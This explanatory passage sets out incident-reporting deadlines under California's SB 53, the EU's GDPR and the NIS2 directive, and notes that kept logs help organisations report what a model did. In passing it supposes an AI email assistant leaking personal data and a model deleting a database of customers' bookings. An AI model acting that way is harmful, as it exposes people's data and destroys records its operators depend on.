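California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law defines these incidents narrowly, focusing mainly on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks.

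A leak from an email assistant would normally fall outside these rules but within older ones. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires an organisation to notify the regulator within 72 hours of discovering a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A breach includes accidental loss or destruction as well as disclosure, so deleting a database of customers' bookings could count. The EU's NIS2 directive requires operators of essential services, such as energy companies, to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

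These deadlines often pass before the cause is found. An organisation that has kept logs can at least report what the model did, when it stopped and whose data it affected, and add the cause later.
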